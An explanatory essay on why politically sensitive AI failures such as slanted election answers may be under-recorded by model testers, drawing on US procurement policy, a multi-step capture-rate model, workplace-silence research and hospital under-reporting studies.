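# Why politically sensitive AI failures may go unrecorded

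## What makes an AI failure politically sensitive, and how it can go unrecorded

AI failures include a chatbot inventing a court case, a hiring tool ranking one group of applicants below another, and a model leaning towards one party when asked about an election. Under-recording occurs when somebody could have logged such a failure but the record omits it, mislabels it or leaves the revealing detail blank. A record's capture rate is the share of failures that appear in it.

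All records of AI failures are incomplete, but this distorts comparisons mainly when some kinds of failure are missed more often than others. Companies, regulators and researchers use these records to decide which problems are big, so a kind of failure that testers log a third of the time will look smaller than one they log nine times in ten, even if the two are equally common. Politics is one possible cause of this unevenness, since a tester may fear for their career, a manager may worry about the company's image, and an agency head may fear losing the current government's support. Researchers have measured losses of this sort in hospitals, police forces and aviation, but much less in AI, so much of the argument rests on comparison with those fields.

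### Who does the recording

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text that write replies to whatever a user types. An evaluator is a person or body that tests such a model. Some work for the company that built it, while others work in universities, specialist firms or government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department. A developer's safety team finds, assesses and reduces failures in its models. Its members see the model more closely than anyone else, but they are paid by the company whose product they criticize.

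Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to find its faults, before or after release. One tester may spend a week trying to get a model to give a recipe for nerve gas, while another asks it the same question about two politicians to see whether the answers match. Testers usually produce a log of prompts, replies and comments, most of which stays inside the company.

Some of it reaches the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known faults. Cards often summarize the training process, the risks the developer found, its remedies and the model's scores on standard tests, according to *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's guidance to federal agencies.

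AI incident databases collect outside reports of harm or near harm involving AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the main databases define an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition that requires some actual harm. The OECD's monitor finds its cases in the press, and the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public.

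### What makes a category sensitive

A category of failure is politically sensitive when one side of a public dispute could use a record of it against the person or organization that made the record. Sensitivity does not depend on severity. A model that helps with nerve gas is far more dangerous than one that writes a flattering poem about one president and refuses to write one about the next. But no faction defends nerve gas, so a tester can record that failure without antagonizing anyone.

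Different failures embarrass different people. For example, if a screening tool marks down CVs with names common among Black applicants, recording the fault gives evidence to critics who think the industry is careless about discrimination. It may also make the tester look like an activist to managers or funders who dislike the subject.

Bias against conservatives or majorities draws criticism from the right. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another model that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The first example matches Google's Gemini, which Google stopped from generating images of people in February 2024 after a public outcry. An engineer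 who had logged that fault before release would have created evidence that the company's critics on the right could use.

Answers on elections, immigration or the Middle East are awkward in another way, because opposing sides often each call the same answer biased against them. To log a reply about Gaza as biased, a tester has to say which side it favors, and colleagues may read the entry as a statement of the tester's own politics. Recording that a model repeats a government's line is risky mainly for testers whom that government can punish. A tester in Beijing who logs a Chinese model's evasions about Tiananmen Square takes a risk that a tester in Washington does not.

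### How the sensitive set moved in the United States

Any list of sensitive categories goes out of date, and in the United States the categories have changed quickly since early 2025. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had sent new terms to the outside partners of its AI Safety Institute. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted partners to have, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". By April, the president's directive against such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

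In May 2026 NIST changed the wording again, removing "safety" from the name of the partners' group, now the NIST AI Consortium, and told existing members to sign an amendment. As of October 20, 2026, the list of expertise that NIST wants from members did not include safety, fairness, responsible AI or "ideological bias". Bias is still a research subject for one of the consortium's six task groups, which has the word in its title and works on misinformation among other faults.

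Members can also now say less in public. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may describe the consortium publicly only in set wording and should send opinion articles to the agency for clearance. As written, these rules cover statements about the consortium, not the publication of test results, but a cautious legal department might read them as banning both.

Trump's order of July 23, 2025 mattered more to companies because it affected their sales to the government. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If a vendor breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

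The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the chief ideological threat, and its definition of DEI could affect what testers record. The definition includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", which on a plain reading covers the screening tool that marks down Black applicants. But it also includes the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A tester at a federal supplier could therefore report the fault within the terms of the order and still get into trouble for using one of these concepts to explain it.

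Vought turned the order into procurement rules in December 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, which must give staff a way to report outputs that break the two principles. Agencies that want more than the minimum paperwork may ask a vendor for the results of its own bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that this leaves vendors to evaluate themselves. The objection has force because the company running the test loses the contract if the results are bad. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

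By October 2026 two parts of the government were applying the policy differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, issued a contract clause that mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that several commenters had objected to the phrase. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. They must also tell the government within seven days of any material change that materially increases bias in a model's output, and the government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause caps a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

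The Pentagon, by contrast, reminded its buyers in an October 20 memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, and gave them template language for enforcing the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the order. An archived copy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains two relevant instructions to NIST. One was to revise the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and remove its references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. In CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, analysts at Georgetown University noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March list of the agency's tasks under the plan, includes the revision. In August, the web page for NIST's *AI RMF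 1.0* still described the new version as in progress.

The other instruction was to study leading Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". At the end of September 2025, CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI reported that these models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it compared them with. NIST still had such tests on its task list in March 2026. An American agency takes about as little political risk as possible in recording this kind of failure, because the government asked for the tests and the results embarrass a foreign rival. The same passage of the plan does not include a request to test American models for repeating the US government's positions.

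The documents show that the kinds of failure that could hurt an American developer in 2026 differ from those in 2024, so a count of "bias" failures that spans the two years may combine different kinds of failure. They don't prove that anyone logged more failures of one kind or fewer of another. The order and the contract rules could have either effect. A reporting channel and a government test should reveal more slanted answers, while the threat of losing a contract gives a vendor's staff a reason to record fewer of them.

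### Six steps from failure to record

Suppose a tester at an AI developer asks a model to write two campaign speeches, one for a candidate from each main party. The model writes one speech but responds to the other request with a lecture. This failure can be lost at any of six points before it reaches a public record.

1. *Noticed.* Someone has to see the failure as a failure. One lecture looks like ordinary caution, and only the pair of replies reveals the slant, so a tester who never runs the second prompt sees nothing wrong. Automated monitors do not remove the need for people. Yan and colleagues found, in work on cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, that people reported 38.3% of incidents and monitors the rest.
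2. *Judged reportable.* The tester decides whether this is the sort of thing the log is for. If the log asks for harm, it is fair to wonder whom an unwritten speech has harmed.
3. *Raised.* The tester tells a colleague, files a ticket or speaks up in a meeting. People in many lines of work keep quiet at this point about problems they have plainly seen.
4. *Correctly labelled.* The ticket may go in as "political bias", "unneeded refusal" or "tone". All three are defensible, and only the first will turn up when somebody later searches for political bias. Public databases have the same trouble: Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people may classify one incident differently, and that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers all its entries.
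5. *Kept.* The entry has to survive the merging of duplicates, the closing of old tickets and any review by managers or lawyers.
6. *Passed outward.* Somebody puts it in the system card, sends it to a regulator or submits it to a database.

Only the first five are necessary for a failure to enter a company's internal log. A capture rate is therefore always specific to a particular record, and the same failure can have a high rate in the ticket system and a rate near zero in public records.

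### The capture rate

Call the share of failures that get past each step its pass rate, p. The capture rate C is then the product of the pass rates:

C = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each rate applies only to the failures that passed the previous step. The third, for instance, is the share of failures already judged reportable that someone raised with a colleague. Defined this way, the rates multiply to an exact product even if the steps are not independent. An investigator who instead multiplied by the share of all failures that someone raised would count some losses twice.

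An invented example shows how the losses build up. Suppose a neutral and a sensitive category of failure each occur 1,000 times. Testers notice both equally well, but more of the sensitive failures are lost at each of the next three steps. For simplicity, no failures are lost at the last two steps.

| Step | Neutral: pass rate | Neutral: left | Sensitive: pass rate | Sensitive: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
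| Noticed | 0.9 | 900 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Judged reportable | 0.8 | 720 | 0.6 | 540 |
| Raised | 0.9 | 648 | 0.6 | 324 |
| Correctly labelled | 0.9 | 583 | 0.8 | 259 |

The record contains 583 failures of one kind and 259 of the other, so anyone who trusted it would think the first problem was more than twice as large. Nobody in the example ordered a cover-up, and most people at most steps did log the sensitive failure. But a little reluctance at each of several steps is enough to keep many failures off the record. Over six steps, 53% of failures are recorded if 90% pass each step, and 26% if 80% do.

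Mislabelling can distort the record further because it usually moves a failure into another category. In the table, it removes about 65 sensitive failures. If all of those were recorded as neutral, the record would show 648 neutral failures and 259 sensitive ones, a ratio of 2.5 when the true ratio is 1.

Recorded failures equal actual failures multiplied by the capture rate, so you cannot tell from the record alone whether a lower count reflects fewer failures or less complete recording. The figures 583 and 259 could come from two problems that each occurred 1,000 times but had different capture rates. They could also come from problems with the same capture rate, 0.583, if the sensitive failure occurred 444 times instead of 1,000. Telling these cases apart takes an independent count, made by other people or by another method. Both counts must also use the same definition of a single failure.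 Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a fault that recurs, or one that spreads across many uses of the same model, should count once or many times.

### Other explanations for a thin record

Politically sensitive failures may be rarer than other failures. Developers know which subjects cause scandals and may train their models hardest on those, in which case a short list of political failures would reflect good work. Outsiders can check by running the same prompts and counting the failures. If they find as few as the log contains, there are no missing records to explain.

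Politically sensitive failures may also be harder to define. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a model was "neutral" on immigration more easily than about whether it gave a wrong date. The objections that helped push "unbiased AI principles" out of the civilian contract clause suggest that even buyers and sellers with lawyers struggle to define such terms. Testers who cannot tell whether an answer counts as a failure will log fewer of these failures, even if they are not afraid to report them. If vagueness is the cause, the record should be just as thin for vague failures that harm no one's reputation, such as a dull style or poor gardening advice.

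A failure may also go unrecorded because the test had a different purpose. A team hired to check whether a model helps with biological weapons has no reason to log a slanted answer about Gaza. Vought similarly allows in his guidance that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. Researchers can account for differences in purpose by comparing only tests whose stated scope included the sensitive category. But politics may have influenced the choice of scope itself, and this comparison would miss that.

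The last rival explanation is that the record may hold too many political failures, because the press likes to cover them. A chatbot that insults a president makes headlines, while one with bad arithmetic does not, so databases that draw on news reports will record only the first. One episode may even produce several entries, but the capture formula assumes at most one record per failure. Separate figures for public databases and companies' internal logs would help, because the two may err in opposite directions. Testers may be reluctant to log a failure that the press then covers widely once a user finds it.

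## Why people keep quiet about problems they have seen

A tester who notices a slanted answer and thinks it belongs in the log still has to report it, and people in many kinds of work don't report the problems they see. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to describe staff across an organization withholding information about problems. They wanted to explain how keeping quiet becomes normal for a whole workforce, which the timidity of a few employees cannot explain.

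### How a workforce learns silence

Morrison and Milliken's explanation starts with managers. Most people dislike criticism and tend to dismiss it or attack whoever delivers it. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their article, they write that managers find criticism from subordinates less accurate than criticism from their own bosses, and more of a threat to their authority. Managers may also hold three unstated beliefs: that staff are out for themselves, that the people at the top know best, and that agreement is healthy while dissent is not.

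Managers who expect to learn nothing from their staff make decisions centrally and see little point in staff surveys or other channels for bad news. When somebody objects to a plan, they attribute the objection to self-interest or a failure to understand. If they ask for opinions, they ask people who are likely to agree with them. Morrison and Milliken expect all this to be worse in tall hierarchies, under tight cost control, and where the top team has been together for years or differs from the staff in age, race or sex.

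Staff then try to work out together what their managers' behavior means. Suppose someone criticizes a policy and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues may decide that the criticism was the cause, and as the story spreads, the whole office may come to believe that critics are punished. Similarly, after managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may conclude that they ignore all of them. According to the paper, such beliefs often exaggerate the danger, and they form most easily among people who are alike, stay for a long time and depend on each other's work, because they talk to each other most.

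Managers who hear no objections may conclude that everyone agrees and see no reason to change. Staff who feel shut out become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. The head of a safety team could similarly mistake a test log with no political failures for proof that the model behaves well.

### What 40 employees reported

Morrison and Milliken's 2000 article was theoretical, but they and Hewlin then interviewed 40 full-time workers in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about a concern they thought was important. About half were generally comfortable speaking up. Another quarter could do so only with certain people or on certain subjects, and most of this group could discuss a particular task but not wider problems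 in the organization.

The commonest subject of silence was the competence of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned. Eight mentioned ethics or fairness, a category that included discrimination. Most people gave more than one reason for keeping quiet:

| Reason for keeping quiet | Interviewees (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
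| A rigid hierarchy or unsupportive culture | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Upsetting someone or getting them into trouble | 8 |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

More people worried about their reputation than about outright punishment. Milliken and colleagues speculate that coworkers who hear that someone is a troublemaker trust them less, leave them out of discussions and stop helping, until the person can no longer do the job well and loses any chance of promotion. This could happen to a tester known as "the political one" even if no manager decides to punish them.

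The 85% is a share of people, not of problems. Someone who kept quiet once in ten years counts the same as someone who does it every week, so the figure doesn't give a capture rate. The counts for each subject also don't show which problems people hide most, because nobody knows how often each kind of problem came up.

The sample was also narrow. The authors recruited part-time MBA students from four classes at one university by offering a raffle for a restaurant voucher, and most were fairly young and inexperienced. The interviewees were relying on memory. The authors thought that those who wanted to look good probably underreported how often they had kept quiet, since business students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

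### Fear, futility and loyalty

Two testers can leave the same problem out of a log for different reasons. In a 2001 chapter on people who suffer injustice at work, Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos distinguished quiescence from acquiescence. Quiescent employees know that something is wrong, feel angry or afraid, and might speak up after a small push. Acquiescent employees have come to accept the situation as normal and hardly see an alternative. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, an online summary of the chapter, only a large public event will move acquiescent employees to speak up. Pinder and Harlos illustrated this with the wave of assault and harassment allegations in the Canadian military in 1998, but they had no data to test it.

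Resignation could make it hard to tell why a failure went unreported. Suppose a tester files tickets about slanted answers for a year and nobody fixes anything. The tester may eventually stop thinking of slanted answers as failures. An investigator would then find that the tester had not judged the answers reportable, although the original problem was that the earlier tickets led to no fixes.

Pinder and Harlos also counted people as silent only if they withheld their views from those who could change things. By that definition, a team that jokes about its model's politics every day in a chat channel is still silent if it never files a ticket.

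*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) sorts silence by motive. Defensive silence comes from fear, acquiescent silence from resignation, and prosocial silence from a wish to protect colleagues or the organization. A tester might keep quiet to spare a friend who trained the model, or because a leaked ticket could lose the company a federal contract and the team its jobs. Managers are bad at telling these motives apart because a silent person gives them nothing to interpret. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, they may mistake loyalty for laziness, or resignation for admirable restraint.

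Self-doubt is another motive. Brinsfield (2013), in *Employee silence motives*, developed questionnaires for six motives, including diffidence. Self-doubt could matter a lot for political failures, since a tester may not know whether it counts as bias when an AI responds to a request for a campaign speech with a lecture.

Some people keep quiet without weighing the risks. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or improper. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. In later surveys, they measured five of these beliefs, including the belief that speaking up harms a career, and found that the five helped predict silence beyond what other known factors could explain.

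People who keep quiet about a problem aren't always afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's finding that speaking up may simply seem "wrong or out of place". Many people think that politics has no place at work. A tester who thinks so might not file a ticket about an AI's answers on immigration, yet could truthfully say in a survey that they had no fear of reprisals.

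### A rule for speaking up

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to the sums people do, at least roughly, when they weigh up any course of action at work. In its simplest form, a person speaks up if

p × V > q × C

Here p is the chance that speaking up leads to a fix, V is how much the person values that fix, q is the chance of punishment, and C is how bad the punishment would be for them. "Punishment" has to include a bad label and lost friendships, or the rule would leave out the worries that the interviewees mentioned most.

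A politically sensitive finding can change all four terms:

- The chance of a fix (p) falls if managers dispute that the answer is a failure, or if any change would look like bias to the other side.
- The chance of punishment (q) rises because politicians, journalists and customers may take an interest in the record as well as the tester's boss.
- The cost (C) rises if a reputation for being partisan would follow the tester to the next employer.
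- The value of a fix (V) could go either way. A tester who cares about fair elections may be more eager to report a slanted answer than a wrong date, particularly if the slant hurts the party they support.

Political sensitivity does not always reduce recording. A team whose members mostly share one political view might diligently log bias against their own side but overlook bias against the other.

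This example uses made-up numbers to show how the terms combine. Value (V) is 10 and cost (C) is 50 throughout, in the same arbitrary units.

| Finding | p | q | p × V | q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.02 | 6 | 1 | Speaks |
| Harder to get fixed | 0.3 | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | Speaks |
| Riskier to raise | 0.6 | 0.08 | 6 | 4 | Speaks |
| Harder to fix and riskier | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3 | 4 | Keeps quiet |

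The lower chance of a fix and the higher risk together silence this tester, though either alone would not. Both "I was afraid" and "there was no point" would be true explanations. So we can't use the counts of reasons in the 2003 interviews to work out how much silence would remain if one reason went away.

The rule leaves out a good deal, including harm to colleagues, which belongs on the right-hand side, and the risk of getting into trouble later for having hidden a fault, which belongs on the left. It also assumes that people judge the danger calmly. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more readily remember things that fit their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. In the table, a tester whose finding is hard to get fixed keeps quiet if they put the chance of punishment at 8%, even when it is really 2% and they could have raised the fault fairly safely.

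Psychological safety is the belief, shared by the members of a team, that nobody will punish them for raising problems. The idea is closely associated with Amy Edmondson, who studied it in hospital teams and elsewhere. In the rule's terms, psychological safety lowers q. But a team leader can only promise how the team will behave, and much of the danger in a political finding comes from outside the team. A team may also feel safe discussing some subjects and not others. A safety team that talks freely about nerve gas may still avoid talking about Gaza, just as the interviewees could discuss their tasks but not their organization.

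### How silence spreads

People watch each other when deciding whether to speak up, but the rule treats each person as if they decided alone. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 gave some evidence that colleagues also felt uneasy about raising the problem.

In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence" in public opinion. People dislike being isolated, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining support. Those who think they're in a minority say less, which makes their view look rarer than it is and leads more people who share it to keep quiet. In a test team, three people who each privately think the model is slanted could all conclude that nobody agrees with them.

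People may also say the opposite of what they believe. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification and used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. A CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure 16 months before his monarchy ended. According to Kuran, many Iranians who opposed the Shah had hidden their views while the opposition looked weak.

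In his theory people want to stand well with others, but they also pay a price for betraying their own views. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly somebody privately opposes the government, and let S be the share of the public they expect to side openly with the opposition. They join the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the social reward for siding with the government. Each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. When S rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections start to switch.

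Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the government because he considers one person's influence tiny. That reasoning fits a test team less well, because a single ticket can get a fault fixed. His point about dishonesty does apply to logs. A tester who believes an answer is politically biased but files it under "tone" has falsified a preference in a small way.

In Kuran's theory, each person has a level of visible support at which they change sides. Granovetter had earlier defined a similar threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) as the number or proportion of others who must act before a person does. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to ten evaluators who have all seen the same fault.

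Suppose ten evaluators will each speak up only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The evaluator with threshold 0 speaks up first, which is enough for the evaluator with threshold 1. The evaluator with threshold 2 speaks up next, and this continues until all ten have spoken. But if the evaluator with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would speak up, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two.

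The same thing in symbols: let r(t) be the number who have spoken after round t, and F(n) the number of people whose threshold is n or less. (This F has nothing to do with Kuran's.) Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

In the original team, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on up to F(9) = 10, so the count rises to 10. In the altered team, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the count stops at 1.

The two teams are almost identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, yet a manager would hear ten complaints from one and a single complaint from the other. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A lone complaint about political bias may come from a crank, or from the only member of a worried team who was willing to complain first.

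Evaluators also need to see each other's reports. If they can't read each other's tickets, each of them sees a count of zero, and even in the original team only the evaluator with threshold 0 files anything.

The example probably makes groups look more fragile than they are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test and assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. When they simulated groups whose members sometimes act a little early or late, small differences in thresholds mattered much less. At the lower of the two noise levels they mainly used, once one colleague had spoken, an evaluator with a threshold of 2 would have about a 12% chance of speaking in any round. The altered team has two such evaluators, so the chain of people speaking up could well resume. However, chance had weaker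 effects in smaller groups, and test teams are often small.

### How well the theory holds up

Most of the evidence on silence at work comes from asking people about their own behavior and their bosses. An employee who dislikes a manager may report both more fear and more silence, so a correlation between the two doesn't show whether fear caused silence, silence caused fear, or dislike caused both. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, by Morrison and See, describes some better evidence from a laboratory experiment and two surveys they did with Caitlin Pan. People who felt powerless were more likely to withhold concerns, but the effect was much smaller when they thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them.

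*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they hold back, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the other. For a single problem, anything that makes people more likely to speak must make them less likely to withhold, as the decision rule suggests. The rule is a poor guide to how people behave over many problems, because somebody can raise twenty a month and still withhold the three that scare them.

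Speaking up and staying silent also have different causes. Across the 162 papers in the analysis, the belief that speaking up would change something accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up, and psychological safety accounted for 28%, according to Psych Safety's summary. The figures for silence were 11% and 85%. A six-month study that questioned people repeatedly gave similar results, and the researchers found no sign that speaking up or staying silent influenced those beliefs in turn. If this holds for AI testers, a developer that fixes faults quickly may get many more tickets without getting many more about the problems testers are afraid to report. A high ticket count would then be weak evidence that a tester is hiding nothing.

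According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison later reviewed 158 papers and identified the raising of ethical problems as the biggest gap in the field's research. The standard questionnaires cover suggestions and concerns that help the organization, not misconduct, harassment or fraud. A record of a political AI failure that one side of a public dispute could use against an employer is probably more like a report of misconduct than an idea for a better workflow, so averages from this research may understate how reluctant employees are to record such failures.

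Two findings in Morrison's review complicate the original theory. Morrison and Milliken had argued that managers from cultures with strong respect for hierarchy would feel especially threatened by criticism from below. A later study of 33 countries found more resigned and prosocial silence in such cultures, but no more silence from fear. Also, employees with better access to channels such as suggestion boxes reported using them for helpful ideas but becoming choosier about raising anything that might disturb group harmony, although new channels should reduce silence if a lack of them helps to cause it.

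Silence can also be good judgment. *Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021) observes that people could not make decisions efficiently without leaving some things unsaid. A tester who gets one odd reply, can't reproduce it and moves on has arguably done the right thing, since a log full of such replies would be useless. But testers should use the same standard for every subject. They have a double standard if they log a wrong date after seeing it once but a slanted answer only after seeing it three times.

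### Evidence against fear

How much testers have to fear depends on who has the power to punish them or their employer. If fear explains the missing entries, the share of a given kind of failure that testers record should change when the danger changes, even if the failure stays just as common. The political shift in the United States since early 2025 offers one test. Frightened testers should have become less likely to record failures that now endanger their employer, and more likely to record those that no longer do. If the same kinds of failure were missing to the same degree before and after the shift, fear of politics would be a poor explanation. The comparison needs an independent count of failures in both periods, because developers have also retrained their models, which may have changed how often each kind occurs.

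Comparing logs from different places avoids the problem of changing models. Two teams, one in Beijing and one in Washington, could test the same Chinese model with the same questions about Tiananmen Square. If they logged the same share of its evasions, fear of the Chinese government would not be keeping entries out of the Beijing log.

If fear keeps people quiet, the gap in reporting between neutral and sensitive failures should be widest among contractors and junior staff, who are easiest to fire. An equal gap at every level would be evidence against this explanation. A wider gap among junior staff would not prove it, because they also have less influence over what gets fixed and less confidence in their own judgment.

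Investigators could ask testers to assess the same transcripts twice, once under their own names and once anonymously. If testers trusted the anonymity but still reported as few sensitive failures, fear would be a less likely cause than vague definitions, a feeling that politics is out of place, or a belief that reporting is pointless. Earlier tickets can help distinguish among these other causes. If developers have fixed sensitive faults as often as others, testers have little reason to think reporting is pointless.

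If nobody saw a failure, fear of speaking up can't explain why it went unrecorded. An investigator who later shows testers a pair of campaign speeches, one from each of two prompts, may find that they had run only one of the prompts. That would usually point to a badly designed test, unless the testers skipped the other prompt because they didn't want to know the answer.

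## Hospitals: harm that staff do not report

Hospitals are a good place to measure under-recording because investigators can compare staff reports with patients' medical records. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Both times, the hospitals' own systems were missing a lot of harm, most often because staff did not think of it as something to report.

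### Comparing reports with medical records

In both studies, physicians read the medical records of a national sample of patients and listed the harm the patients' care had caused, including harm that nobody could have prevented. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether it had recorded those events.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) reports hospitals' answers to questions about 293 harmful events among patients who went home or died in hospital in October 2008. All 189 hospitals had an incident reporting system, but they had recorded 40 of the events (14%), including 2 of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability.

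HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had missed 49% of the events, and HHS OIG could not determine whether they had captured another 16%. The hospitals had recorded the other 94 events, so their capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

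The 2012 figure of 14% covers incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure also counts harm that hospitals found by other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the 94 events, and patient monitoring systems flagged 40%. Some of the large increase may therefore come from auditors and software rather than from more reporting by staff. Voluntary reports on their own probably still miss most harm. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* summarizes, concluded that such reports find about 4% of what reviewers find by searching records for warning signs.

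### Why staff did not report

In the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why each missing event had not been reported. The administrators thought staff had probably not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this type of event, but did not this time | 25% |
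| Nobody could see an error | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

The answers were similar in the later study. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, often because they saw them as known complications of treatment. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness. Hospitals said only 8% were events their systems should have caught.

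Reporting rates also depended heavily on the type of event. In the 2012 findings, staff had reported all five falls that caused an injury, but only 1 of 17 catheter problems and none of the 24 cases of fluid overload from a drip. Hospitals train staff to report falls. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators HHS OIG interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report. If an AI developer trained its testers in detail on invented facts but never mentioned slanted answers, it could get the same pattern even if the testers were willing to report both.

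### How much of this could be fear

Given these explanations, fear could account for only a limited share of the unreported harm. Even if fear were the reason for every case in which staff did not report an event they usually report, removing it would have raised the capture rate in 2012 from 14% to 38%, and most of the harm would still have gone unreported. The administrators suspected instead that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

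Hospital staff reported serious and temporary harm at almost the same rates in 2012 (12.9% and 14.2%), and HHS OIG found no difference in the later study either. This is weak evidence against fear as the reason for not reporting. Staff who feared getting into trouble might report serious harm less often, but serious harm is also harder to hide, and the two effects could cancel out.

The explanations in the table don't rule out fear, because they came from administrators, and nurses may not tell administrators that they are afraid. Staff may also not report harm because they expect nothing to change, since only 5 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study led to a change in policy or practice.

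Fear can also influence what people count as harm. Administrators said that 12% of the events went unreported because nobody could see an error, which suggests that many staff think reports are for recording mistakes. In a hospital that punishes mistakes, a nurse has a motive to decide that a bleed was just a side effect. The nurse may sincerely believe it, and a survey years later can't show whether fear influenced that belief.

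Hospitals do not always tell regulators about the events they record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked the 94 recorded events against the rules of the states and of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals should have reported 15 of these events to one or both, but reported only 5. Two of the 10 unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. An earlier HHS OIG study, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, found that the main problem was hospitals not knowing about the events. The hospitals had already recorded these 10, so that problem can't explain why they went unreported.

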